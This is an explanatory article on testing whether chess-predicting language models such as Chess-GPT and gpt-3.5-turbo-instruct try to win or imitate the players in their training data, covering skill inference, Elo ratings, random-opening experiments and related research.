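# Testing whether a game-predicting model tries to win or imitates players

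## What is a game predictor?

A game predictor is a machine-learning model trained to predict the next move in recorded games, or the next character of the text that records them. Given the opening moves of a chess game, such a model produces a plausible next move. If someone adds the opponent's reply and asks for another move, the model can keep playing, and several of these models play chess well. It is harder to say whether they play well because they pick the moves that give them the best chance of winning, or because they continue the game as players of the strength shown so far would.

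Researchers use three behavioural tests to distinguish a model that tries to win from one that imitates players. They put random or bad moves into the game history, start the model from positions one side has already won, and change the player ratings the model receives as input. Nearly all of this work uses chess, and much of the original research dates from 2023 and 2024.

### Game records and how a model learns to continue them

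Chess players exchange games as text files in Portable Game Notation, or PGN. Readers of an internet newsgroup drew up the standard, rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), so that people could read the files and programs could parse them. An invented record of a very short game, with some header lines left out, looks like this:

```
[White "Player A"]
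[Black "Player B"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "1250"]
[BlackElo "1100"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

The header, in square brackets, gives the players' names, their ratings and the result. Each numbered entry below it gives White's move and then Black's. A move is written as a capital letter for the piece (N for knight, no letter for a pawn) followed by the square it moves to; "x" marks a capture and "#" marks checkmate. Black loses this game by playing 3... Nf6, which attacks White's queen but lets it take the pawn on f7 with checkmate. Moving a pawn to g6 instead would have blocked the queen's path.

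Most of the training games in this field come from the free chess site Lichess, which publishes its games as monthly PGN files. In *CHSM8*, a report on a chess model of that name, Badanin (2026) counted 7.95 billion standard rated games in the archive up to June 2026.

A predictor that works on text learns by next-token prediction. A token is a unit of text: a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, over and over, through the whole collection. In symbols, training minimises

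L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the t-th token of the record and p is the probability the model gave it. In the game above, once the text has reached "3. Qh5", the right answer is "Nf6", because that is what Black played. The loss falls when the model puts more probability on the losing move and rises when it favours the sound one. The winner of the game matters to this formula only in so far as the result is itself part of the text.

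To get a move from the trained model, one gives it the game record up to its turn and has it generate the next few characters. One can sample at random from its probabilities, which gives varied play, or always take the most probable continuation.

### Elo ratings

The ratings in the header are Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength that predict the score of a match. Only the difference between two ratings counts. Score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0; then a player rated A who meets a player rated B has an expected score per game of

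E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A player rated 1400 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, against a player rated 1300. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 64 points.

Researchers mostly use the formula to work out a model's rating from its score against an opponent of known rating. Badanin's model won 139 games, drew 283 and lost 577 against a chess program set to a rating of 2000. That is a score of 0.281, which gives the model a rating of 1837.

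According to the FAQ for the chess program Stockfish, a rating is relative to a group of opponents, and ratings from groups with different reference points can't be compared. Lichess ratings, tournament ratings and ratings measured against a weakened chess program use three different scales, so a modest gap between ratings from different papers means little.

### Three kinds of predictor

Chess-GPT is a pair of small language models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, that saw only chess records in training. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained them from random weights on 16 million Lichess games. Each token is one of 32 characters, and the text starts with the first move, so the models receive no player names or ratings. They also weren't given the rules or a picture of the board, yet the larger model made legal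 moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not reciting games it had seen.

Researchers still use the recipe. The small chess language models in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) also take the game record as input and work without search or any estimate of a move's value. They can be a good deal stronger than Chess-GPT. The CHSM8 base model, which has 210 million parameters and was trained on 1.07 billion games, scored 0.72 against the larger Chess-GPT over 200 games.

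General language models can also be game predictors if their training text included enough chess. A well-known example is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to Lichess with a small program that sent it the game so far under a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. The model had played at least a few thousand moves without producing an illegal one. Karvonen's post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) puts its rating at about 1800. The post also mentions that the training data of GPT-4, a related model, included game records of players rated above 1800. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on similar records. The model is also not quite a pure predictor, because OpenAI had trained it further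 to follow instructions.

Today's general models play better than the older model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. But their makers trained them extensively after the prediction stage, so their moves no longer simply continue a game record. The older model is therefore better suited to studying imitation.

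Researchers built the Maia models to predict the moves humans make at a given rating. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes the original Maia, from 2020, as a set of separate networks, one per rating band. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that takes the board position and both players' rating categories as input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its objective as matching human play at that level, including mistakes. Because Maia is designed to imitate players, it is a useful reference point for models when it is unclear whether they imitate players or try to win.

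Such models are measured by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the model's top choice is the move the human played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, the newest version, and 52.0% for Maia-2. A GPT-3.5 model, a general language model not designed for the task, scored 53.7%, slightly above Maia-2, although it had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves. The Go program KataGo includes a counterpart to Maia, a human-imitation network that takes the players' strength and era as inputs.

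The models differ in what they receive, and this limits which tests apply to them:

| System | Earlier moves in the input | Ratings in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT | the whole game, up to 1,023 characters | none |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | the whole game | optional, in the header |
| Maia-2 | none, only the current position | both players |
| Maia-3 | the last seven positions | both players |

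### Engines, and Stockfish as opponent and judge

A chess engine picks its moves differently. It explores candidate moves and their continuations (the search) and assigns a number to the positions they lead to (the evaluation). In the basic scheme, called minimax, the engine considers the opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, then its own best answer to that reply, and so on as deep as time allows. It then plays the move that leaves it best off against the best replies. Stockfish, which many people consider the strongest engine, works along these lines, with many shortcuts to skip unpromising branches. This procedure is built to win and makes no reference to what a human would have played.

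Experimenters use Stockfish as an opponent because they can weaken it by choosing a skill level or setting a target rating. Level 0, the weakest, plays at a rating of about 1300. Karvonen found that thinking time hardly changes this, since level 0 with 0.1 seconds per move still scored 45% against a copy of itself with 10 seconds. Against level 0, the larger Chess-GPT scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. By the Elo formula, the larger model's rating is roughly 1400.

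Stockfish at full strength also serves as the judge of positions and moves. It gives its evaluations in centipawns, originally hundredths of the value of a pawn. In recent versions the unit has a new meaning: +100 centipawns, or +1.00, stands for a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 for an almost certain draw. Humans convert their advantages less reliably, so Lichess uses its own conversion, fitted to real games. For an evaluation of c centipawns it comes to

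Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·c))

At 0 centipawns this gives 50%, at +100 about 59% and at +300 about 75%. The curve flattens towards the ends, so the same loss in centipawns can be serious in a level game and almost harmless in a won one. A drop from 0 to −300 is a loss of 25 percentage points, while a drop from +1000 to +700 is a loss of fewer than 5. This matters for any experiment that starts from lopsided positions.

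The evaluation already assumes that the player finds the best move, so no move can raise the winning chances, and a worse move lowers them. A move that lowers them sharply is a blunder. Stockfish does not label blunders, and each website or study sets its own threshold. Jiao and colleagues, for instance, count a move as a blunder if it lowers the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.

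### Why the history of a game hardly matters to the best move

In chess the strongest move depends on where the pieces stand and whose turn it is, and hardly at all on how they got there. The exceptions come from a few rules:

- A player may castle (move king and rook together) only if neither piece has moved before.
- A pawn may capture another pawn *en passant* only on the move right after that pawn's two-square advance.
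- A player may claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times.
- A player may also claim a draw when fifty moves by each side have passed without a capture or a pawn move.

A few extra entries next to the diagram cover all of this. Monroe and colleagues note that these entries make the state of a chess game Markov, meaning that the rest of the game's history doesn't affect what can happen next.

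Earlier moves help to predict a person's next move, even when they do not change which move is best, because people follow plans over several moves and show their weaknesses as they play. While developing Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues found that the model's accuracy rose substantially when they gave it the seven preceding positions as well as the current one. Increasing the number of preceding positions from seven to thirty-one brought no significant further gain.

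This difference makes dependence on earlier moves informative. If an experimenter changes the history of a game but keeps the position, the best move stays the same, outside the exceptions above. If the predictor's move changes anyway, something other than the merits of the position has affected the choice. But "best" here means best against the strongest replies. A player who wants to beat a particular opponent could reasonably judge from the earlier moves how weak that opponent is, and then try a trap that a strong opponent would refute.

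### Good play and the aim of winning

Carlini wrote of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that "this model is not playing to win". He thinks it plays well because most games posted online are of high quality, so the move it predicts is usually a good one. He also gives an example in which it predicts a bad move. After 1. e4 e5, he had White play 2. Ke2, a joke opening called the Bongcloud, which exposes the king and gains nothing. Any sensible developing move is a good reply, but the model played 2... Ke7, which copies the joke and is one of the worst moves available. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious and that their opponents tend to join in, as happened in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. One reply to one prompt is too little to settle anything about the model, but this reply is hard to explain as an attempt to win.

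Cases like this are easy to miss in ordinary games, and a high rating does not rule them out. Badanin cites a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues that models trained on human games can outplay those humans if they stick closely to the moves they assign the highest probability. This is probably because different players make different mistakes but find many of the same good moves, so the most probable move is less often a mistake. Karvonen trained one version of his model on games in which Stockfish played White at a rating of 3200. A perfect imitator of that player would play just as well without aiming to win. Strong play alone therefore does not show whether a predictor is trying to win.

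## How would an imitator and a win-seeker behave differently?

An *imitator* plays as the players in its training data would have played, given everything in its input. A *win-seeker* picks the moves it expects to give the best result, whatever the input suggests about the players. The two often choose the same move, but if an experimenter changes the evidence about who is playing and keeps the position the same, only the imitator should change how it plays.

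### The two hypotheses as formulas

An imitator usually doesn't know how strong the players are, and it needs to. Players at different levels play different moves, so, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) points out, a model with a single prediction per position can't come close to matching all of them. A good imitator has to estimate the level, and while it is unsure it has to hedge. The probability it gives to a move m is

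P(m | s, h, r) = Σₖ P(m | s, k) · P(k | h, r)

where s is the position, h the moves so far, r the header with any ratings in it, and k a level of skill. P(m | s, k) is how often players of level k choose m in this position. P(k | h, r) is how likely it is that the player to move has level k, given the earlier moves and the header. Estimating the level from the moves, and then predicting moves of that level, is *skill inference*.

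The idea is older than chess-playing language models. In *Performance and Prediction*, Haworth, Regan and Di Fatta (2010) created artificial players of graded skill and used a person's moves to calculate the probability that each one had been playing. They then defined a composite player whose move probabilities are given by the sum above. At every move, it plays like level k with the probability calculated for level k. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a cruder version, with a separate small language model for each skill level. It picks the model that assigns the game's moves the highest probability and predicts with that model alone.

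Training could produce something close to this sum in a neural network like Chess-GPT, even though nobody programs it in. Karvonen hypothesised that Chess-GPT computes the board position and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move in the last layers.

The formula leaves out the plans that people follow from move to move, so a model that changes its move when the history changes may just be continuing a different plan. Skill inference predicts more specifically that the *quality* of the moves will change.

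The win-seeker's rule is shorter:

m* = argmaxₘ E[result | s, m]

The win-seeker picks the move with the highest expected result, with results scored as in the Elo formula. Its choice doesn't depend on h or r, except for the few facts that are part of the position, such as those about castling and repetition.

But the expected result depends on the opponent, so a win-seeker can benefit from using the opponent's earlier moves. In a 1978 wager, for example, grandmaster Walter Browne played queen against rook against the chess program Belle, which had a table of perfect play for that ending. Browne, who had the queen, had 50 moves to capture the rook or give mate. He failed in the first game and succeeded in the second on the last move. Haworth and colleagues calculate that Belle could have used an estimate of Browne's skill four times to choose correctly between moves that its table ranked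 as equal. It chose correctly once, and a correct choice on any of the other three occasions would have given it the one extra move it needed.

Earlier mistakes by its own side, by contrast, give a win-seeker no reason to play worse.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two kinds of player. In this made-up example, strong players find the best move 60% of the time and blunder on 2% of moves, while weak players find the best move 30% of the time and blunder on 12%. Before the game starts, the imitator assigns equal probability to the two kinds, so it predicts the best move with probability 0.45.

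Now let the side to move have made ten moves, two of them blunders, and let the imitator register only whether each move was a blunder. A strong player produces a given sequence of this kind with probability 0.02² × 0.98⁸, or about 0.00034. For a weak player it is 0.12² × 0.88⁸, or about 0.0052, which is 15 times as much. By Bayes' rule the probability that the player is weak is

P(weak | h) = 0.0052 / (0.0052 + 0.00034) ≈ 0.94

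and the predicted best-move rate is 0.06 × 0.60 + 0.94 × 0.30, or about 0.32. The same calculation for other histories gives:

| Earlier moves by this side | Probability of a weak player | Predicted best-move rate | Predicted blunder rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Ten, no blunders | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Ten, one blunder | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Ten, two blunders | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

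If a win-seeker finds the best move in 50% of positions of this difficulty, its rate is 50% in every row.

The imitator's rate must stay between 0.30 and 0.60 because it is an average of the two kinds of player's rates. If a real model plays worse than the weakest players in its data, skill inference alone can't explain it. The most likely cause is then distribution shift, a difference between test inputs and training data that makes a model less accurate.

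Blunders are also less evidence that a player is weak when the other moves are excellent. If the imitator also takes best moves into account, and the other eight moves were all best moves, the probability that the player is weak is only 0.12, even with the same two blunders. A couple of bad moves in a master game should therefore affect the imitator's play much less than twenty random ones.

A header that states a player's rating changes the imitator's initial estimate of that player's strength. If it raises the initial probability of a strong player from 0.5 to 0.95, then after the two-blunder history in the table, the probability of a weak player is 0.44 and the best-move rate is 0.47. An imitator should weigh the header against the moves, so a high stated rating should reverse part of the drop in best-move rate that a bad history causes. Experimenters can test for this effect as well as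 for the drop itself.

Real players span a range of skill rather than falling into two kinds, which makes the inference less certain. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, applied Bayes' rule move by move to games between players of similar rating. Their measure of skill rose steadily from 1.07 for players rated about 2100 to 1.32 for players rated about 2700, or about 0.04 per hundred rating points. But when they estimated it from one player's moves in one game, the estimates for players rated around 2400 had a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.07. One game is therefore enough to distinguish players only if their skill differs widely. A well-trained imitator should respond strongly to a history full of blunders, but only slightly to one that is a little worse than usual.

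The rates above assume that the model samples its moves from its predicted probabilities. If it always plays the most probable move instead, its play changes only in positions where a different move becomes the most probable. Weak players' errors are spread over many different moves, so the best move may still be the most probable one even for them. In those positions, a perfect imitator plays the same move as a win-seeker.

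### The model's own moves as evidence

So far, an experimenter has supplied the history of moves. In a normal game, the model generates half of those moves itself, and an imitator treats its own moves as evidence too. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for sequence models in general.

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from records of the expert, without seeing where the prize was, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it has to guess, but it still predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. It treats its own guess as if it carried the same information about the prize as the expert's choice.

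Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. The correct inference from an action that the expert took, and from one that the model took itself, is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The "do" marks an action as an intervention from outside the recorded process. For such an action, the term P(a | θ) drops out because the hidden fact did not influence the choice. A model with ordinary next-token training uses the upper formula for every action, since its input is one stream of text that doesn't mark who produced which part.

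Ortega and colleagues simulated repeated pulls on a slot machine with five arms, one better than the rest, and an expert who usually pulls the best arm. An imitator that treated its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best tended to repeat its first choices, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. When it did not treat its own pulls as evidence, it tried more arms and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs.

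In chess, the hidden fact is the player's strength. Suppose the imitator in the worked example happens to sample a blunder on its first move. The probability that the player is weak rises from 0.5 to 0.86, and the predicted best-move rate falls from 0.45 to 0.34. If the imitator's own moves did not count as evidence of the player's strength, the rate would stay at 0.45. A win-seeker that blunders once keeps playing at its usual strength.

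An imitator's good moves raise the estimate of the player's skill, just as its blunders lower it. Sampling each move from the mixture is equivalent to drawing a skill level at the start and keeping it for the whole game. So the best-move rate does not fall on average; over many games it stays at 0.45, while in single games it drifts towards 0.60 or 0.30. An imitator's blunders should therefore cluster in some games more than the difficulty of the positions explains.

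Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the rest of the input already reveals the hidden fact, as a header with ratings would if the model relied on it. Chess-GPT receives no header, so the effect should be larger there.

### Copying players who want to win

Imitating and trying to win are harder to tell apart than the formulas suggest, because the players in the records were themselves trying to win. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats human chess players as imperfect players who share the goal of winning but differ in how much computation they can do. A model that copies them also copies their attacks, traps and attempts to save lost games, so a game in which it clearly plays for mate doesn't refute the imitator hypothesis. The tests can show whether the model keeps playing to win when the evidence about the players changes.

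An intermediate hypothesis is that the model is a *conditional win-seeker*, which pursues the best result only when its input suggests that a strong player is moving, and otherwise plays like the weaker players it has seen. This is plausible because a network might learn to work out which moves win in order to predict strong players well, and training would then reward using that ability only in games where the players seem strong.

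After a history of bad moves, a conditional win-seeker plays worse, just as an imitator does. The two should differ in games where the earlier moves look strong, in positions where strong humans usually go wrong. There, the imitator makes the same mistakes about as often as those humans do, while the conditional win-seeker avoids the ones its own calculation can detect. The conditional win-seeker's change from strong to weak play may also be more abrupt than the gradual decline in the table above, though this would be hard to see in noisy data.

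Another mixed case arises when the header already contains the result. With "1-0" at the top, a predictor playing White favours moves that winners made. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this apparent win-seeking can go wrong systematically.

In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses, so the best plan is to choose three diamonds. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A predictor trained on these players and asked for a winner's first move therefore gives a heart a probability of ⅔, although it would play the remaining turns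 perfectly after a diamond.

An imitator chooses moves as if a weaker player were going to take over later. In chess, it would avoid a sacrifice that wins only if five accurate moves follow, if the players in its data usually failed to find them. A win-seeker would judge the sacrifice by whether it could find those moves itself.

Douglas and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games removes the problem and leads to optimal play. In a small tic-tac-toe experiment against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it was asked to win and moved first. This kind of training makes an imitator more like a win-seeker, so it matters whether the model being tested has had any.

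### What each test predicts

The first test puts random or bad moves into the history. The worked example implies that an imitator should then play weakly. Karvonen's post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* applies the same reasoning to games that open with twenty random moves. The players are probably not strong, so a good predictor should continue with legal but weak moves. A win-seeker should play the resulting position as well as any other position of the same difficulty.

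It helps to separate bad moves by the model's own side from bad moves by the opponent. An imitator may play worse after either, because people mostly play opponents of similar strength, so a weak opponent suggests that the player is weak too. A win-seeker might set a trap after the opponent's bad moves, but its results should not get worse.

In the second test, the model takes over a position that one side has already won. An imitator should treat the position as evidence of how well each side is playing. Di Fatta and colleagues found that among players rated about 2400, the winner of a game showed more skill in that game than the loser (1.23 against 1.15 on their scale). An imitator that takes over the losing side should therefore predict slightly weaker moves for it. On the winning side, it should copy people with a big lead, who Di Fatta and colleagues suspect often play safely and tolerate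 small errors. A win-seeker should convert the win as reliably as it can. On the losing side, it should choose the move with the best remaining chance, but if every move loses against good defence, the aim of winning doesn't determine which one it picks.

The third test changes only the stated rating. A win-seeker's own stated rating should make no difference to its moves. Jiao and colleagues varied the rating given to Maia-2, a known imitator, while keeping the position and the network fixed. They gave both players the same rating and counted how often Maia-2's top choice was the best move, which was 14% of the time for ratings below 1200, 62% for 1400 to 1599 and 89% for 1800 to 1999. They had selected positions where Maia-2 switches from a blunder to the best move as the rating goes up, so the typical effect is much smaller.

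| Change to the input | Imitator | Win-seeker | Conditional win-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad moves by the model's own side | Plays worse | Same strength | Plays worse once its side looks weak |
| Bad moves by the opponent | Probably plays worse | Same or better results | Plays worse if this makes its own side look weak |
| Won position | Plays as leading players do, slips included | Converts as reliably as it can | Converts reliably if its side looks strong |
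| Lost position | Plays as losing players do | Seeks the best remaining chance | Seeks it only if its side looks strong |
| Lower rating for the model's side | Plays worse | Same strength | Plays worse below some level |

The imitator and the conditional win-seeker have nearly the same entries, so a drop in strength does little to distinguish them. It can be evidence against an unconditional win-seeker, once we have ruled out confusion.

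### Changing what the moves achieve

All three tests look for play that stays the same when it should, but we can also look for a goal by checking whether behaviour changes when it should. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

The paper illustrates this with a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it goes left. If instead the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it should aim away from the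 cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not adapt when the pipe gets wider, because its fit was an accident.

Applied strictly, the definition excludes most trained models, because a network's parameters are fixed once training ends and it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues accept this and treat the training process and the model together as the agent, since training under different conditions would have produced different behaviour. That answer is awkward for a chess predictor, because its training process adapts to what players did. If players had preferred losing moves, it would have produced a model that plays losing moves. One can still ask whether the finished model adapts to changes it can read in its input, but this goes beyond their definition.

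The history test has a weakness, as the comparison with the rock shows. Maia-2 receives only the current position and the players' ratings, so a random opening can't change its choice of move in a given position. It would pass the test perfectly, even though it was designed to imitate players. An unchanged choice is evidence of win-seeking only if the model could have responded to the change in history.

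A test similar in spirit to the work of Kenton and colleagues would change the goal, for instance by announcing that the player who gets checkmated wins. A win-seeker that correctly interpreted the announcement would start exposing its king. An imitator would do so only if its training data contained games played under such a rule, or something similar enough to generalise from. A tester can put the announcement in a general language model's prompt, but not in Chess-GPT's, because Chess-GPT accepts only moves as input.

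## Does a predictor play worse after random moves?

Chess-GPT plays much worse after random moves. In Karvonen's 2024 tests, the larger model scored 69.6% against Stockfish's weakest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% in games that opened with twenty random moves. A model that imitates players should weaken in this way, but a model that tries to win could also score badly if it handles strange positions poorly.

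### Chess-GPT after twenty random moves

Karvonen had both sizes of Chess-GPT play Stockfish 16 at level 0. Each model played 5,000 games that started normally and 5,000 that began with twenty random moves, ten for each side. The random moves stayed in the game record, so the model received them as input.

| Model | Normal start | After 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 69.6% | 16.7% |
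| 25 million parameters | 49.6% | 15.7% |

Karvonen calls these figures win rates, although a draw counts as half a win. Because the model can take in only about 92 turns of text, he stopped each game at turn 90 and had Stockfish evaluate the position. He gave the win to a side that was ahead by more than 100 centipawns and otherwise counted the game as a draw.

Across 5,000 games, chance shifts a score by little more than one percentage point either way, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. By the Elo formula, the larger model fell from about 140 points above its opponent to about 280 below, and the smaller model fell from level with its opponent to about 290 below.

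The random moves also cut the larger model's lead from 20 percentage points to one. This would be expected if both models are imitators, because both would then be copying weak players, and a bigger network is not much better at that. Monroe and colleagues found that extra size improves the predictions of their Maia-type models several times more for strong play than for weak play. But the random moves could also have confused both models and brought them down to the same level.

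Karvonen's lower scores of 64% and 46%, also from the normal start, come from another set of games. They are probably lower because Stockfish had more time to search. It had 0.1 seconds per move in those games, while in the 5,000-game matches it could examine at most 100,000 positions per move, which took much less time. Karvonen does not give this explanation, but extra time per move gave Stockfish level 0 an edge of about this size over a copy of itself.

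*Mixture of Masters* retested the larger model in 2026, also from the normal start and with the same limit of 100,000 positions, and the model scored only 54.1%. One likely reason is the paper's rule that a single illegal move loses the game. When the same researchers blocked illegal moves in five models derived from Chess-GPT, the scores rose by 11 to 15 points. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but Karvonen measured the drop from 69.6% to 16.7% in a single set-up.

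### Are the positions to blame?

Random moves often leave one side far ahead. If this luck decides most games, even a much stronger player will score close to 50%. But luck can't explain Chess-GPT's results, because it would have pulled the larger model's score towards 50% and left the smaller model's unchanged, and both ended far below 50%.

Random positions might still have hurt the model's results in some other way, so Karvonen ran a control. Posting as karvonenadam in a forum discussion, he reported matches between two levels of Stockfish, with 5,000 games per condition and 0.01 seconds per move. These are the stronger level's scores:

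| Match | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

The margin of error is about one point. Karvonen considered the match between levels 2 and 0 the closest to Chess-GPT's situation, and twenty random moves made no difference in that match. He was unsure how to interpret the rise to 72.8% in the other match. One possible reason is that the stronger level always played White, and a random position may favour the side that moves first.

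The control shows that twenty random moves do not always cancel a stronger player's advantage. It is weaker evidence about why Chess-GPT got worse. Stockfish works out its move from the position, so a history of bad moves can't confuse it or make it copy weak players. Both sides in the control were also the same kind of program. Chess-GPT learned from human games, and strange positions may favour a player that calculates over one that relies on familiar patterns.

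Unfamiliar positions alone can make a neural network play much worse. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess network trained on an engine's evaluations of moves. A version with 9 million parameters reached a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The paper attributes the drop to distribution shift. The network's only input is the current position, so it could not have inferred from earlier moves that the players were weak. Ratings from two forms of chess are not strictly comparable, but a drop of about 500 points is at least as large as Chess-GPT's.

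Another network kept some of its skill in Horde chess, an even stranger game in which White has only pawns and no king. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) entered it in tournaments against weak levels of a Stockfish variant. It came third in ordinary chess, close behind level 3. In Horde chess it came last, but still won 107 of its 500 games.

Maia-2 would be a better control for Chess-GPT because it learned from human games but doesn't take the move history as input. If Maia-2 with fixed ratings also lost most of its strength after random openings, the most likely cause of Chess-GPT's drop would be the positions, whereas if Maia-2 kept most of its strength, the most likely cause would be the history.

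### Random openings and a random opponent

People had already argued in 2023 about how OpenAI's models handle random openings. A Twitter post described an experiment in which the models seemed to play much worse after random first moves, but its author later deleted it. Acher (2023) investigated the claim with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in *Debunking the Chessboard* and concluded that the original result was not reproducible.

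The model played Stockfish in 73 games that opened with ten random moves, and it made an illegal move in only two. It failed more often in 439 normal games (16%), mostly because it wrote a result such as "1-0" instead of a move. A model that had lost track of the board would have made many more illegal moves after a random opening, so the low count is some evidence against severe confusion. It doesn't show that the model still played well, because a model would make legal moves whether it was imitating weak players or trying to win.

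Acher did not estimate a rating from these games because the random moves usually gave one side a clear advantage. He could have corrected for this by having the model play each opening once from each side, and having a second player of known strength do the same. Without that, nobody can tell from his games whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct loses as much strength as Chess-GPT. The moves also came after a header that named Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, with ratings of 2885 and 2812. With such a header, even an imitator might lose less strength than Chess-GPT did.

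Acher also had the model play full games against an opponent that picked every move at random. Of the 61 games, 45 contained no illegal move. The model won 44 of these and drew the other by repetition. In 13 of the remaining 16 games, the model moved a pawn to the last row without naming the piece it should become. In the other three, it started writing a comment instead of a move.

This result is only weak evidence that the model tries to win, because almost anyone who knows the rules and can spot a free piece beats a random mover. Acher's results for other OpenAI models show how easy the test is. In games without illegal moves, GPT-4 scored 58.5 out of 59 against the random mover, although its rating against Stockfish was only about 1370. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo won all six of its legal games against the random mover and lost both of its legal games against Stockfish. Even if gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct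 had played several hundred rating points worse against the random mover, it would probably still have won nearly every game.

### Whose bad moves were they?

Acher's two tests also differ in who made the bad moves. In the random openings, both sides made them, as in Karvonen's experiment. Against the random mover, only the opponent made them, and the model's own earlier moves were good enough to win.

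An imitator should respond to bad moves by either side, but more strongly to its own side's, because those are direct evidence of the strength it should copy. The opponent's moves are only indirect evidence of that strength.

The made-up strong and weak players from the earlier worked example show how large the difference can be. Suppose that a player's opponent is of the same kind in 80% of games. If each side has made ten moves and the imitator registers only the blunders, Bayes' rule gives these best-move rates for its next move:

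| | No blunders by the opponent | Two blunders by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No blunders by its own side | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Two blunders by its own side | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The opponent's blunders alone lower the rate by 0.11, and its own side's blunders alone lower it by 0.22. Once its own side has blundered, the opponent's blunders make hardly any further difference. So if Chess-GPT is an imitator, most of the drop in Karvonen's experiment should come from the random moves on its own side.

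A random opponent may harm a predictor's play even less if the training data include games in which a strong player faces random moves. Karvonen mentions in the forum discussion that he trained another model mainly on Stockfish's games and added a few in which Stockfish played a random mover, hoping to make the model stronger. Stockfish is very strong, so there is little reason to expect an imitator that learned from those games to play worse when only its opponent moves at random.

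People have used the same idea to question tests of general language models. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the most impressive game LLMs can play well*, one participant relayed a report that most models draw most of their games against a random mover, and that the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, won 47%. Another participant doubted that this measured the models' ability, because random play "screws up the implied persona". On this view, the opponent's absurd moves make the game look like one between bad players, so the model plays badly too.

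The argument is plausible for random openings, where both sides make absurd moves, but weaker for a random opponent. A random mover should usually lose quickly to a competent program, so a model that had learned from many records of such games should also beat a random mover quickly. It is unclear how many of these records general models have seen. Acher's 44 wins are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that a random opponent is enough to make a model play hopelessly.

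A chat model may do poorly against a random mover just because it is bad at playing chess in a conversation. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that only the most powerful reasoning models of the time could consistently beat a random mover, even when they could ask for a list of legal moves. Their performance also varied widely with the format of the conversation and the prompt. In Acher's tests, GPT-4 made an illegal move in 26 of its 85 games against the random mover.

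An experimenter could find out whose bad moves matter by putting blunders into one side's history at a time. The final score would be a misleading measure of the effect. An opponent's blunders usually leave the model with a better position, so the model could win more games while choosing worse moves.

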